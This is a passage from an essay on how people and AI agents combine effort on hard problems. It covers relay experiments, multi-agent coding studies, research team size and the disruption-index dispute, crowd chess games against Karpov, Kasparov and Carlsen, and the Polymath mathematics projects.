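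A single value of λ probably can't hold for every size of workforce. With a λ of 0.4, a thousand researchers would progress only 16 times as fast as one, which seems far too pessimistic when most fields have more than 16 separate questions to work on. The formula also allows enough people to make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell thinks is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools can raise the maximum speed of progress. An accurate simulator of the production line, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell writes that how quickly such tools improve has "barely been studied".

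### Passing on a half-solved problem

When people can't work on a chain of steps at the same time, they can still take turns. Ought (2018), a research organisation, ran experiments on how well this works for hard thinking. It was interested in "factored cognition", the idea that people can solve complex problems by breaking them into small pieces that each make sense to someone who knows nothing about the rest.

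*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the simpler of the two designs. A programmer spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle that required code, then left notes and code for the next programmer, who had seen none of the earlier work. The 103 programmers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Programmers working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle, so 48 hours should have been enough to solve at least 32.

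One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole turn just to read it. A player in that position adds nothing, and neither does the next one if the notes stay the same. If catching up takes eight minutes of a ten-minute turn, only two are left for new work, so a problem that needs an hour of new work takes 30 people and five hours. The player who recalled the ten-page document made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

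The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code remained to the end, and nobody found it in the ten minutes available. Some groups learned to spend part of a turn tidying the notes for the next player, writing checks for finished pieces, or keeping a to-do list.

These failures don't prove that relay work can't succeed. Many players were strangers with little practice at it, some could not have solved the puzzles alone, and the organisers spread them thinly over 40 problems. Goldhaber and Evans did not compare the players with a matched group of people working alone, and they conclude only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay.

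Ought's other design split a question into a tree of smaller questions. Groups of seven to ten people answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Only a few questions were finished in the one-hour sessions, though Ought thought the groups could learn to solve them reliably with more time and practice.

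Checking someone else's reasoning in pieces is easier, but not by much. In a later experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review and made a claim about it, supported by a small tree of arguments and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step, and the claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. With the best settings, 10 of 24 true claims passed, as did 1 of 25 false ones. However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and other settings lowered accuracy from 69% to as little as 55%.

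Some of the mistakes came from evidence that was hard to convey in short quotations. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could tell from several remarks that the characters were older, but no short quotation made this clear.

### Teams of AI agents

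AI agents allow a cleaner test of the same ideas, because a team can add a fully trained member immediately, without recruiting. The new agent still has to learn about the particular job. *SquidAgent* (2026) points out that a single agent does this once, while parallel agents must each discover the same conventions.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with teams of agents that had the same computing budget, using models from 2025. On financial analysis, where agents could look into different sources at the same time, the best type of team raised the average score from 35% to 63%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each move depended on the last, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

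Teams also fall short of the speedup that Amdahl's law allows. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave programming jobs to teams of up to five language-model agents. Teams with assigned tasks were typically 1.36 times as fast as one agent, while teams that divided the work themselves were only 0.88 times as fast. Agents in the self-organized teams sometimes overwrote each other's files or started a step before the one it depended on was ready. On mostly sequential jobs, teams with assigned tasks processed nearly six times as much text as one agent and were 13% faster.

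A small gap between two people's responsibilities can make work done in sequence fail. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), eight agents each did one step of a calculation, and all ten attempts failed over whether to round the numbers at every step or only at the end. The agents discussed rounding every time but never settled it, because none of them was responsible for deciding.

Handing work over can still be worthwhile when whoever is doing a long job gets worse at it as it goes on. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) had an AI model reconcile a ledger one transaction at a time. The model made more mistakes as its record of earlier steps grew, so passing a short summary to a fresh agent every five steps gave better results on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They also describe work by Meyerson and colleagues, who used separate agents for each of a million steps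 in a disc-moving puzzle and made no errors. A short note can describe the exact position of the discs, but it can't convey everything a mathematician has learned from a month of failed attempts.

### A hundred people for a year or one person for a hundred years

A hundred people working for a year and one person working for a hundred years put in the same amount of labour. If the job is labelling photographs, the results would be about equal, but the hundred people would finish 99 years sooner. If a hundred-year job includes one month of work that must be done in sequence, they still finish in about 13 months. But if a tenth of the job is sequential, they need almost eleven years, because that part alone takes ten.

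For research, a λ of 0.5 implies that the hundred people would make as much progress in their year as one person makes in ten years. The person with a century would get ten times as far, or somewhat less if each discovery makes the next one harder. Long experiments widen the gap. Someone with a hundred years can run fifty two-year experiments in a row, designing each one using the results of the earlier ones, while a hundred people with one year can't complete even one.

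The hundred people have the advantage when a problem needs many different attempts, or knowledge from many fields that would take one person decades to learn. They are also more likely to include someone with an exceptional talent. And they can notice one another's mistakes, while a lone thinker could spend decades on a wrong assumption that a colleague would have questioned early on. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

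A hundred people working for a year are therefore better than one person working for a century at mapping a disaster, screening chemicals for a new drug or translating a library. The one person would do better on a long proof or a theory in which every part depends on the others. Nobody can work for a hundred years, but a mind that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could do a century of thinking in a year. Its experiments would still take as long as anyone else's.

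## Team size and specialisation in scientific research

Scientific research is a better test of how people's abilities combine on hard problems than short laboratory tasks, because the work takes years and each paper lists who did it. Teams now write most papers in most fields, and their papers are cited more than those of single authors. It is much harder to tell whether teamwork causes the higher citation counts, or whether it makes research less original.

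### The growth of research teams

Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) counted the authors of 19.9 million papers and the inventors on 2.1 million US patents.

| Field | Measure | Start of the data | Around 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Authors per paper | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Mathematics | Authors per paper | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| Mathematics | Papers by two or more authors | 19% | 57% |
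| Social sciences | Papers by two or more authors | 17.5% | 51.5% |
| Patents | Inventors per patent | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The data start in the mid-1950s for papers and in 1975 for patents. Expensive equipment can't explain the whole trend toward teamwork, which also reached mathematics and the social sciences. Teamwork grew nearly as fast in fields where the number of researchers rose slowly, so the growth of the profession doesn't explain it well either. The arts and humanities were the only fields where single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

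In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations lowered the ratio by only 5–10%. The change was greatest among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, single-author papers were more likely than team papers to be in this group, though they were also more likely to get no citations. By 2000, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single-author paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

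These figures compare whole teams with single people. Team papers in science had at least 3.5 authors on average in 2000, so 2.1 times the citations is no more than 0.6 times as many per author. If each author spent as much time on the paper as a single author would have, teams earned fewer citations for the time spent. But people often work on several joint papers at once, and the records don't include how they divided their time.

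Prize-winning work also tends to come from larger teams. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same decades and broad fields. A few very large collaborations can distort such an average, since a single paper with a thousand authors among about 470 would raise it by about two.

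### The burden of knowledge

In 2009 Benjamin Jones proposed that research teams have grown because of what he called the burden of knowledge. Each discovery adds to what the next researcher has to learn before reaching the frontier of a field. Researchers can respond by training for longer or by mastering a narrower area. Those who specialise need colleagues for the parts of a problem outside their area. Jones found that, over time, inventors made their first invention at a later age, specialised more and worked in larger teams.

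Jones (2010), in *Age and Great Invention*, found that innovators have not made up for a later start by becoming more productive beyond early middle age. If someone's best years end at 45, starting at 30 instead of 23 reduces those years from 22 to 15. The loss is worse if people have the most raw ability when they are young.

Suppose a problem draws on four subjects, and each takes five years to learn. A polymath with a 40-year career could learn all four and have 20 years left for research. If four specialists learned one subject each, they would each have 35 years left. They could spend about 43% of that time explaining things to one another and still have as much research time per person as the polymath. If the problem drew on eight subjects, the polymath would spend the whole career studying.

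On problems like this, even the most talented individual cannot match a team. But team members need time to share what they know, and an idea that depends on seeing two subjects together may never occur to anyone if each person knows only one of them. Groups in the hidden-profile experiments often failed to share even facts that could be stated in a sentence, and a specialist's knowledge can take years to convey.

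The burden of knowledge is probably not the only cause of the trend towards larger teams. Communication has also become cheaper, and people in some fields now receive authorship for contributions that were once mentioned only in the acknowledgements.

### A score for disruption

Citation counts don't distinguish a paper that changes a field's direction from one that refines what everybody was already doing. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, is an attempt to do so. It assumes that if a paper replaces earlier work, later authors will cite the paper without citing the work it built on:

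Disruption index = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. Researchers call papers with positive scores disruptive and those with negative scores developmental. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 when the count covers the five years after publication.

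Suppose a new paper has one reference. Five later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and three cite only the reference, so the index is (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3. The table shows how the index changes when the research stays the same but the reference list changes.

| Reference list | F | B | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier paper | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| That paper and a popular one on methods | 4 | 3 | 93 | 0.01 |
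| No references in the database | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the second row, 91 later papers cite the methods paper, and one of them also cites the new paper. That one moves from F to B, the other 90 are added to R, and the score falls almost to zero. In the third row, the database has lost the new paper's reference list, so no later paper can be counted as citing those references, and the new paper gets the highest possible score. Most disputes about the index concern one of these two effects.

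Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that a paper can score 0.33 when only three later papers enter the calculation, too few to show that it was a breakthrough. They also examined the data behind an article in *Science* that linked disruption to younger scientific workforces. Iraq and Nigeria had the largest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 34.3% for India and 26.9% for China. This may be because scientists in smaller research systems replace internationally known references with local ones, in which case the index would reflect citation habits rather than originality.

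### Whether small teams are more original

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) applied the index to 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software, and concluded that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology while large teams tend to develop them. According to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), teams of three or fewer more often introduced new ideas and drew on older, less popular work. Large teams more often built on recent successes, which Wu, Wang and Evans attributed to a lower tolerance for risk. If they are right, the burden of knowledge forces researchers into teams that are less likely to change a field's direction.

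The main objection is that the length of reference lists could produce the pattern. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli tested this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), using 18,644 articles from the journal *PNAS*. From 2011, authors could choose a longer, online-only format that went through the same review. Articles in that format had an average of 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, and their disruption scores were closer to zero. The extra references accounted for the whole difference in scores.

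Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles published from 1995 to 2015, adjusting for the number of references and citations. The index now rose with team size, but by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of 25. They argue that Wu, Wang and Evans made a tiny difference look large by converting scores to percentiles. Most papers score so close to zero that a small change in score moves a paper past many others.

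Huang and Xie concluded that large teams are more disruptive than small ones. They randomly deleted references from team papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, and disruption under the standard index then rose with team size. Single-author papers more often have very short reference lists, which receive the highest disruption scores. They do not always have fewer references on average, though. In the 1980s they averaged 24.7, compared with 22.3 for papers with ten or more authors.

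Huang and Xie also proposed a new index, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. To check it, they compared recognised breakthroughs with ordinary papers. In each of six collections, the new index scores a randomly drawn breakthrough higher than a randomly drawn ordinary paper at least 94% of the time. The standard index does so 73% of the time for Nobel Prize-winning papers, but only 26% for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year.

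Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They argue that the new index labels almost everything important as disruptive. One of their examples is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of very cold matter, made from sodium atoms. Another group had just made one from rubidium, so the sodium paper extended a discovery rather than replacing it. Its score is −0.55 on the standard index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers with negative scores on the standard index, 106 have positive scores on the new one.

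The worked example shows why this happens. Suppose the new paper also cites an obscure report that no later paper cites. The standard index stays at 0.3, but the paper scores 7/7 = 1 against the obscure report alone, so the new index rises to 0.65. More generally, suppose *N* later papers cite a paper and *a* of them also cite a given reference. The score against that reference is negative only if *N* − 2*a* is below zero, which means that more than half of those papers also cite the reference. Highly cited papers rarely have many references that meet this condition. The new index may therefore partly measure a paper's fame, and larger teams' papers are more famous on average.

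Lin and colleagues also compared papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. In each group, team papers were more likely than single-author ones to be among the 5% with the most developmental scores, especially when the team had ten or more members. Large teams could produce strongly developmental papers more often and still have a slightly higher average score, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the result about averages.

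It isn't clear whether researchers should hold the number of references constant when they compare small and large teams, a dilemma that *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes. If large teams have long reference lists because each author adds a few papers, the lists distort the comparison and researchers should adjust for them. But if a large team cites more because it combines and extends more existing work, the long list reflects how it develops science, and adjusting for it removes a real difference. As of late 2026, the evidence does not justify confidence that either small or large teams are more disruptive.

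### Who ends up in a large team

None of these researchers assigned scientists to teams at random, so even a perfect measure of originality would not reveal the effect of team size. Able scientists attract collaborators and money. Suppose half of all scientists write papers that get 20 citations, the other half write papers that get 10, and team size has no effect. If the stronger scientists lead 80% of large-team papers and 20% of small-team papers, large-team papers will average 18 citations and small-team papers 12.

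The problem being studied also affects the size of the team. A particle detector needs hundreds of people whether or not it finds anything surprising, while someone developing a new theory may be able to work alone. Projects can also gain authors because they are going well. Comparing papers from the same field and decade removes only some of these differences.

Huang and Xie left papers with no citations out of the comparison. These made up 39% of single-author papers and 14.5% of those with ten or more authors. Some were probably editorials or comments rather than research. But if many were failed attempts at original work, the remaining single-author papers make working alone look better than it is.

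Huang and Xie accept that they can't estimate the effect of adding an author. The record is even less informative about a research funder's choice between one project with ten scientists and ten projects with one each. The ten projects would perhaps produce ten papers, and the best of them might be more original than the team's single paper even if the average one were worse. A funder could test this by inviting groups of ten scientists to apply and drawing lots to decide which groups receive a joint grant and which receive ten individual grants.

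### The dispute over declining disruption

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the index famous in 2023 by using it to study 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They reported that the average score of papers fell by at least 92% in every field between 1945 and 2010. If science became less original as teams grew, the way people now combine their work may be partly responsible.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline to missing references, the third row of the worked example. A fault in plotting software had hidden about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1 from the original charts, although they were still included in the averages. Most of these works had no references in the database. Holst and colleagues checked 100 of the papers and 100 of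 the patents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Older records were more likely to be missing them. When the works that scored 1 were excluded, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk, the original team, replied that a decline remains even under their critics' own statistical model. A paper's predicted disruptiveness score falls by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel Prize-winning one. They also criticised the open database that Holst and colleagues used for part of their work. About a fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and the whole set included 456 *For Dummies* guides and some Dr. Seuss books. Such works have no references because their authors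 didn't cite anything. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues opened, 48 were also in the original study's database, which had the correct references for 45 of them.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on August 12, 2026. By then the critics' title said only that errors "can partially drive" the decline. Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where several of the critics work, said in a statement that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes the remaining decline as large. Both descriptions can be accurate because most papers score close to zero, so a fall that is small compared with the original one can still be large compared with ordinary differences between papers. A rise of 0.082 would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile.

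Longer reference lists could explain some of what remains. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. As lists grow, so does R, which pushes scores towards zero, an effect Petersen and colleagues call citation inflation. In their simulation of a growing scientific literature, the index fell as lists lengthened and began to rise as soon as they stopped the lists from growing. In their analysis of real articles from 1995 to 2015, hardly any trend remained after they allowed for references and citations.

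Park and colleagues answer that the decline also appears when they leave R out of the formula. If the structure of the network alone were responsible, that version would still show a decline when they shuffle citations at random, but it does not. Petersen and colleagues think changes in citation habits can still affect this version. For example, B rises when authors follow online links between a paper and its references and cite both.

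The best evidence for a real decline comes from work that doesn't use citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in car designs, Brazilian music and Japanese woodblock prints. Exceptions such as fetal surgery and recent AI research suggest that the index doesn't fall automatically everywhere.

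The studies on the list are less independent than their number suggests. Park, Leahey and Funk helped compile it, the search mainly covered works that cite four well-known papers on disruption, and many of the studies apply similar indices to overlapping databases. One of the studies found that the share of papers with positive disruption scores fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Because the total number of papers grew so much, this means fewer breakthroughs per paper, but it doesn't mean that science is running out of new ideas.

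### More research for the same progress

Economists compare research effort with its practical results instead of counting citations. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) studied how much research it takes to keep technology improving. (This is Charles Jones, who wrote about weak links, not Benjamin Jones.) According to The Economist's summary, they concluded that technological progress in many industries takes more research every year.

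Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it. If a product improves by 2% a year with 100 researchers, and later by the same 2% with 2,000, research productivity has fallen to a twentieth of its earlier level. This measure doesn't depend on how researchers cite earlier work, but it counts only the results that economists can measure, and someone has to decide which researchers contributed to them.

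Falling productivity could mean that people combine their efforts badly. They may duplicate one another's work, spend too much time coordinating, or crowd into fashionable topics. Wu, Wu and colleagues list several causes of this kind, including peer reviewers who reject unconventional work and researchers who rely on a narrow range of earlier studies. Better institutions could recover some of the loss.

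The remaining problems may also be harder, because researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first. A lone scientist would face the same difficulty as a large group, so reorganising research would not remove it.

The twentyfold fall in productivity per researcher could come from crowding, harder problems or both, and the size of the fall alone can't show how much each contributed. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.4, then 20 times as many researchers working on equally hard problems would make progress only 3.3 times as fast. Crowding alone would reduce productivity per person sixfold, and harder problems would account for the remaining factor of 3.3. If λ is 1, harder problems account for the whole fall.

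Evidence about individuals is more useful for judging whether crowding is the only cause. If it were, a small group working alone on today's problems would progress about as fast per person as its predecessors did. Benjamin Jones's finding that innovators start later and don't catch up suggests that the group would progress more slowly, because each member would still have to learn more before contributing. The burden of knowledge is therefore part of both explanations. Problems are harder for people because each person can learn only so much, and dividing that knowledge among specialists means they have to coordinate.

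Additional researchers can still speed up progress even when productivity per researcher has fallen. In the example, 2,000 people achieve the same 2% a year that 100 once did. But if the problems have become harder, cutting the number of researchers back to 100 would slow progress to about 0.6% a year, assuming a λ of 0.4.

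## Large open collaborations such as Kasparov versus the World, Polymath and Foldit

Unlike a research team, which chooses its members, an open collaboration lets anyone join. It can attract thousands of people, including some with a rare skill whom nobody would have thought to recruit. It also attracts people who know little about the problem, so somebody has to separate the good contributions from the rest. In chess, ratings measure how strong players are alone, and computers can now check some of a crowd's decisions.

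### Karpov against an internet vote

In August 1996 Anatoly Karpov, one of two rival world champions, played a game against anyone with an internet connection. According to RFE/RL's *Russia* (1996), voters had ten minutes to propose each move, and a computer then played the most popular one. About 250 people took part in a typical vote. The voters resigned after 32 moves and four and a half hours.

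Ten minutes left little time for discussion. Voting for a single favourite can also split people who almost agree. If 30% of voters want one strong move, 30% want another and 40% want a weak one, the weak move wins, even if the other 60% would all have preferred either strong move. In *Chess*, a humorous newspaper column, Polhill (1996) blamed split votes for two of the crowd's early moves, but gave no voting figures and mocked one move that is a standard choice among strong players. The lack of discussion probably did more harm than split votes.

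### Kasparov and 58,000 voters

Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated player in the world, began a much slower game against the World Team in June 1999. He moved every 48 hours, and the team had about a day to vote on its reply. Four players aged 14 to 19 each published a recommendation, and a grandmaster moderated. Members could also argue on a public forum and analyse positions with chess programs. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters over four months.

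Most participants in Kasparov versus the World did little except vote. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) put the usual turnout at about 5,000 and estimated that 90–95% of voters saw only the four advisers' suggestions. That leaves a few hundred who read the forum, and 10 to 20 of them became its regular, respected analysts. Marko was the forum's volunteer editor and picked out its most useful posts for everyone else.

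Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, used the forum more than any other adviser. Two of the other advisers had higher ratings. At move 10 she proposed a queen move that nobody had played in a recorded game. According to *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999), she found it while looking at positions on a pocket chess set, then showed it to her two trainers, both grandmasters. She posted the idea on the forum and emailed another adviser, Elisabeth Pähtz, who recommended it too. The move won 53% of the vote, and Kasparov later called it "a great move".

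Krush then built an analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, the best replies to them and the reasons some of them failed. She updated it with ideas from the forum and from players who wrote to her. The tree saved people from re-examining moves already refuted. It also gave voters a detailed case for her recommendations, so strong players who wanted to influence the game had a reason to send her their ideas.

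Several of the World's best moves came about this way. The British grandmaster Jonathan Speelman suggested the team's 15th move, when Krush had originally planned a different one. At move 16 she was concentrating on two other moves until the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman emailed to correct one of her assessments. Khalifman also found the World's 18th move. The other three advisers recommended something else, but Krush backed his idea and it won the vote by 43% to 35%.

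The World followed Krush's advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. One voter recalled that by move 18 he rarely looked at anyone else's suggestions. Thousands of people copying one adviser are not the independent judges that jury theorems assume, so the vote itself added little to the team's strength. The useful work happened before each vote, when people proposed moves to Krush and tried to refute them.

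### How the World lost

After 50 moves, each side had a queen, and only seven pieces remained on the board. The chess programs of 1999 evaluated such positions poorly. Players could look up endings with fewer pieces in tablebases, which list the result of every position if both sides play perfectly, but no tablebase yet covered seven pieces. Later tablebases show that the World could have drawn.

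At move 51, Krush and most of the forum's analysts wanted to move the king into the corner, but a pawn move won the vote by 39% to 34%. A forum member calling himself Jose Unodos claimed to have cast large numbers of fake votes for it. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Two moves later, another member, Martin Sims, disproved that by casting about 5% of the vote himself, for a move that gave away the queen. Cheating on that scale could have decided move 51, but nobody has shown that it did.

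The forum lost the vote again at move 52. Its analysts had spent about 36 hours establishing that one king move would hold the draw, but two advisers preferred another and the moderator argued against the forum's choice. *The Kasparov-World Queen Endgame*, by Krush, Regan and Hodges, adds that a group of Russian grandmasters had not updated the advice on its website. It also points out that the World, unlike Kasparov, had to win a vote for a good move after finding it.

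Kasparov's 58th move reached Krush late because of an email problem, and her reply missed the deadline. Voters chose, by 49% to 44%, a move that the forum already knew would lose. In protest, voters then chose to give away their queen, but Microsoft overruled them. After Kasparov's 62nd move, 51% voted to resign.

In these events, voters appear to have ignored their experts. About three months after the game, Krush and colleagues concluded that the World's 52nd move had lost the game, but they had no tablebase covering all seven pieces. Haworth (2013), in *Chess Endgame News*, checked the ending against complete seven-piece tablebases and found that the first losing mistake came at move 54.

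| Move | Krush's recommendation | What the World played | Result with perfect play afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | King to the corner | Pawn advance | Draw |
| 52 | King towards the centre | King up the board | Draw |
| 54 | Pawn sacrifice | Pawn sacrifice | Loss |
| 58 | Queen move, posted too late | Different queen move | Already lost |

Krush herself recommended the move that lost the game. At move 54 the other three advisers suggested two different queen moves between them, either of which would have kept the draw. The team had played well for forty moves by channelling its ideas through one person, but this also meant that the team adopted her mistake.

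The votes at moves 51 and 52 may still have contributed, since they left the World with a draw that was harder to find. Even Kasparov's published analysis of how he would have won against the best defence at move 58 contained an error, as tablebases later showed. Earlier in the game, forum members could often refute a bad idea within hours, but in the ending neither they nor their computers could reliably tell a drawn position from a lost one.

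### Whether the World was stronger than its best player

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about open science, argues that the World played far better than any of its members could have alone. He thinks it was arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his peak. The World also had the handicap of planning on a public forum, and Kasparov admitted after the game that he had read it.

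Some strong players argue that the average voter's ability was irrelevant because Krush, Khalifman and a few other experts chose the World's moves, which thousands of voters then endorsed. Kasparov himself said his true opponent was SmartChess, the company that managed Krush. Krush rejected this and credited a large number of contributors.

The record gives each side some support. The best-documented ideas came from grandmasters, and another ten thousand voters would hardly have improved the moves. But not all the experts belonged to a team assembled in advance. At move 52, for example, much of the crucial analysis came from Carter Mobley, who posted under the name "Alekhine via Ouija". An open forum let people like him contribute without an invitation.

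Nielsen's estimate of the team's strength rests on a single game, which the team lost. Its best members included Khalifman, who won one of the two world championship titles while the game was in progress and was rated roughly 200 points below Kasparov. Under the chess rating system, a player rated 200 points lower should score about 24%, for example by drawing almost half the games and losing the rest. A single player of that strength could easily have come as close to a draw as the World did.

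The slow pace probably helped the World too. With a day for each move, players can look up openings and move the pieces around on a board, so Kasparov's exceptional ability to calculate in his head gave him less of an advantage. He also had help from two grandmasters and a chess program. Testing whether the World was stronger than its best member would have required Khalifman to play Kasparov alone, with the same time and computers. The game does show that a well-organised crowd can do much better than the one that lost to Karpov.

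In 2025, a crowd of more than 143,000 people did better still, drawing with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, Chess.com).

| | Karpov, 1996 | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People voting | About 250 a move | About 5,000 a move | About 16,000 a move |
| Length of the game | 4.5 hours | Four months | Six weeks |
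| Official advisers | None reported | Four | Five |
| Result for the crowd | Lost in 32 moves | Lost in 62 moves | Drew in 32 moves |

The crowd nearly lost to Carlsen at the start. On move 5, 35% of voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and it finished only 700 votes behind the move that was played. The coach Dane Mattson said that the players later became more organised, identifying disastrous moves in advance and uniting around reasonable ones. Carlsen thought they had played soundly but not very enterprisingly. That style suits a draw, and one of their advisers, the grandmaster Benjamin Bok, might have managed a draw alone. Free chess programs could also beat any human by 2025, so the draw is evidence about human ability only if few of the players consulted one.

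### A proof in 37 days

Mathematicians working together can follow several ideas at once and drop the ones that fail, whereas a chess team has to choose one move before the deadline. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem by posting short, unfinished thoughts. He called the experiment Polymath.

The first problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem. One case of the theorem involves a noughts and crosses board with three cells along each side and any number of dimensions. If someone fills a fixed share of the cells, perhaps 1%, in any pattern, the filled cells must include a complete line as long as the board has enough dimensions. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991 with advanced methods from another field, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

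Work began on February 1. Over the next 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably succeeded. Their argument covered the general theorem as well as the case he had proposed. It took a different route from the one he first suggested, because participants quickly found difficulties in his plan and came up with alternatives.

Polymath's twenty-seven participants were a large team for mathematics but hardly a crowd. A smaller core, including the Fields medallists Gowers and Terence Tao, did most of the work. Either of them might have found a proof alone, given enough time. During the project, Tim Austin was working on a separate proof that drew partly on Polymath's ideas. Polymath's clearest advantage was therefore speed. When someone got stuck, they could post the difficulty, and often another participant already knew how to resolve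 it.

### Shrinking the gap between primes

The best-known later Polymath project shows which parts of a problem suited a group. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. This was the first such proof for any fixed number. Zhang had made little effort to find the smallest number his method allowed, and in June Tao started the project to reduce the 70 million.

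Zhang's proof was easy to divide because it used three quantities, each dependent on the one before, and improving any of them lowered the final limit on the gap between primes. The first measured how evenly primes are spread among certain sequences of numbers. With a better value for it, the argument needed a pattern of fewer whole numbers. Other people could then search for the most compact pattern with that many numbers, and its width gave the new limit. Specialists in number theory worked on the first quantity, while people who were good at computing worked on the last.

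| Date | Who | Length of the pattern | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| July 2013 | Polymath | 632 | 4,680 |
| November 2013 | James Maynard | 105 | 600 |
| April 2014 | Polymath, using Maynard's method | 50 | 246 |

The group reduced Zhang's limit by a factor of about 15,000 in two months, with around ten people making the main contributions. Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, then beat the group's result with a new and simpler method he had developed alone. Tao independently found much the same idea at about the same time. Maynard joined the project, which refined his method and lowered the limit to 246.

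In this case, both of the major new ideas came from individuals, and the group was best at developing them as far as they could go. Polymath's first project produced a new proof, so groups can have new ideas too. But work on the prime gaps had an obvious measure of progress that anyone could see fall from day to day, which a project waiting for an entirely new idea lacks.

### Polymath projects that stalled

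Most of the first dozen Polymath projects did not reach their original goal. In 2010 one of them took on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns endless lists of +1s and −1s. The problem is to determine whether adding up entries at regular intervals, such as every third one, can always produce a running total as large as you like. Participants ran extensive computer searches and reduced the problem to a more manageable form, but then progress stopped.

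Terence Tao solved the Erdős discrepancy problem in 2015 by combining the Polymath project's reduction with newer mathematics. The reduction had gone unused for years until a reader's comment on his blog alerted him to a possible connection between the problem and his work at the time. It is therefore hard to say whether the proof belongs to an individual or a group.

Another project, in 2016, tackled Frankl's union-closed sets conjecture. The conjecture says that if combining any two sets in a collection always gives a set in the collection, then some element must belong to at least half of the sets. The project ended without a breakthrough. In 2022 Justin Gilmer, working alone, proved that some element must belong to at least 1% of the sets, the first fixed percentage anyone had established. Other mathematicians raised the figure to about 38% within days.

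As with prime gaps, Gilmer supplied an idea that many others rapidly improved. But thousands of individuals have failed at such problems without anyone recording it. Polymath's failures are public, so comparing them with the few individuals who succeeded makes working alone look better than it is.

### Trusting proofs from strangers

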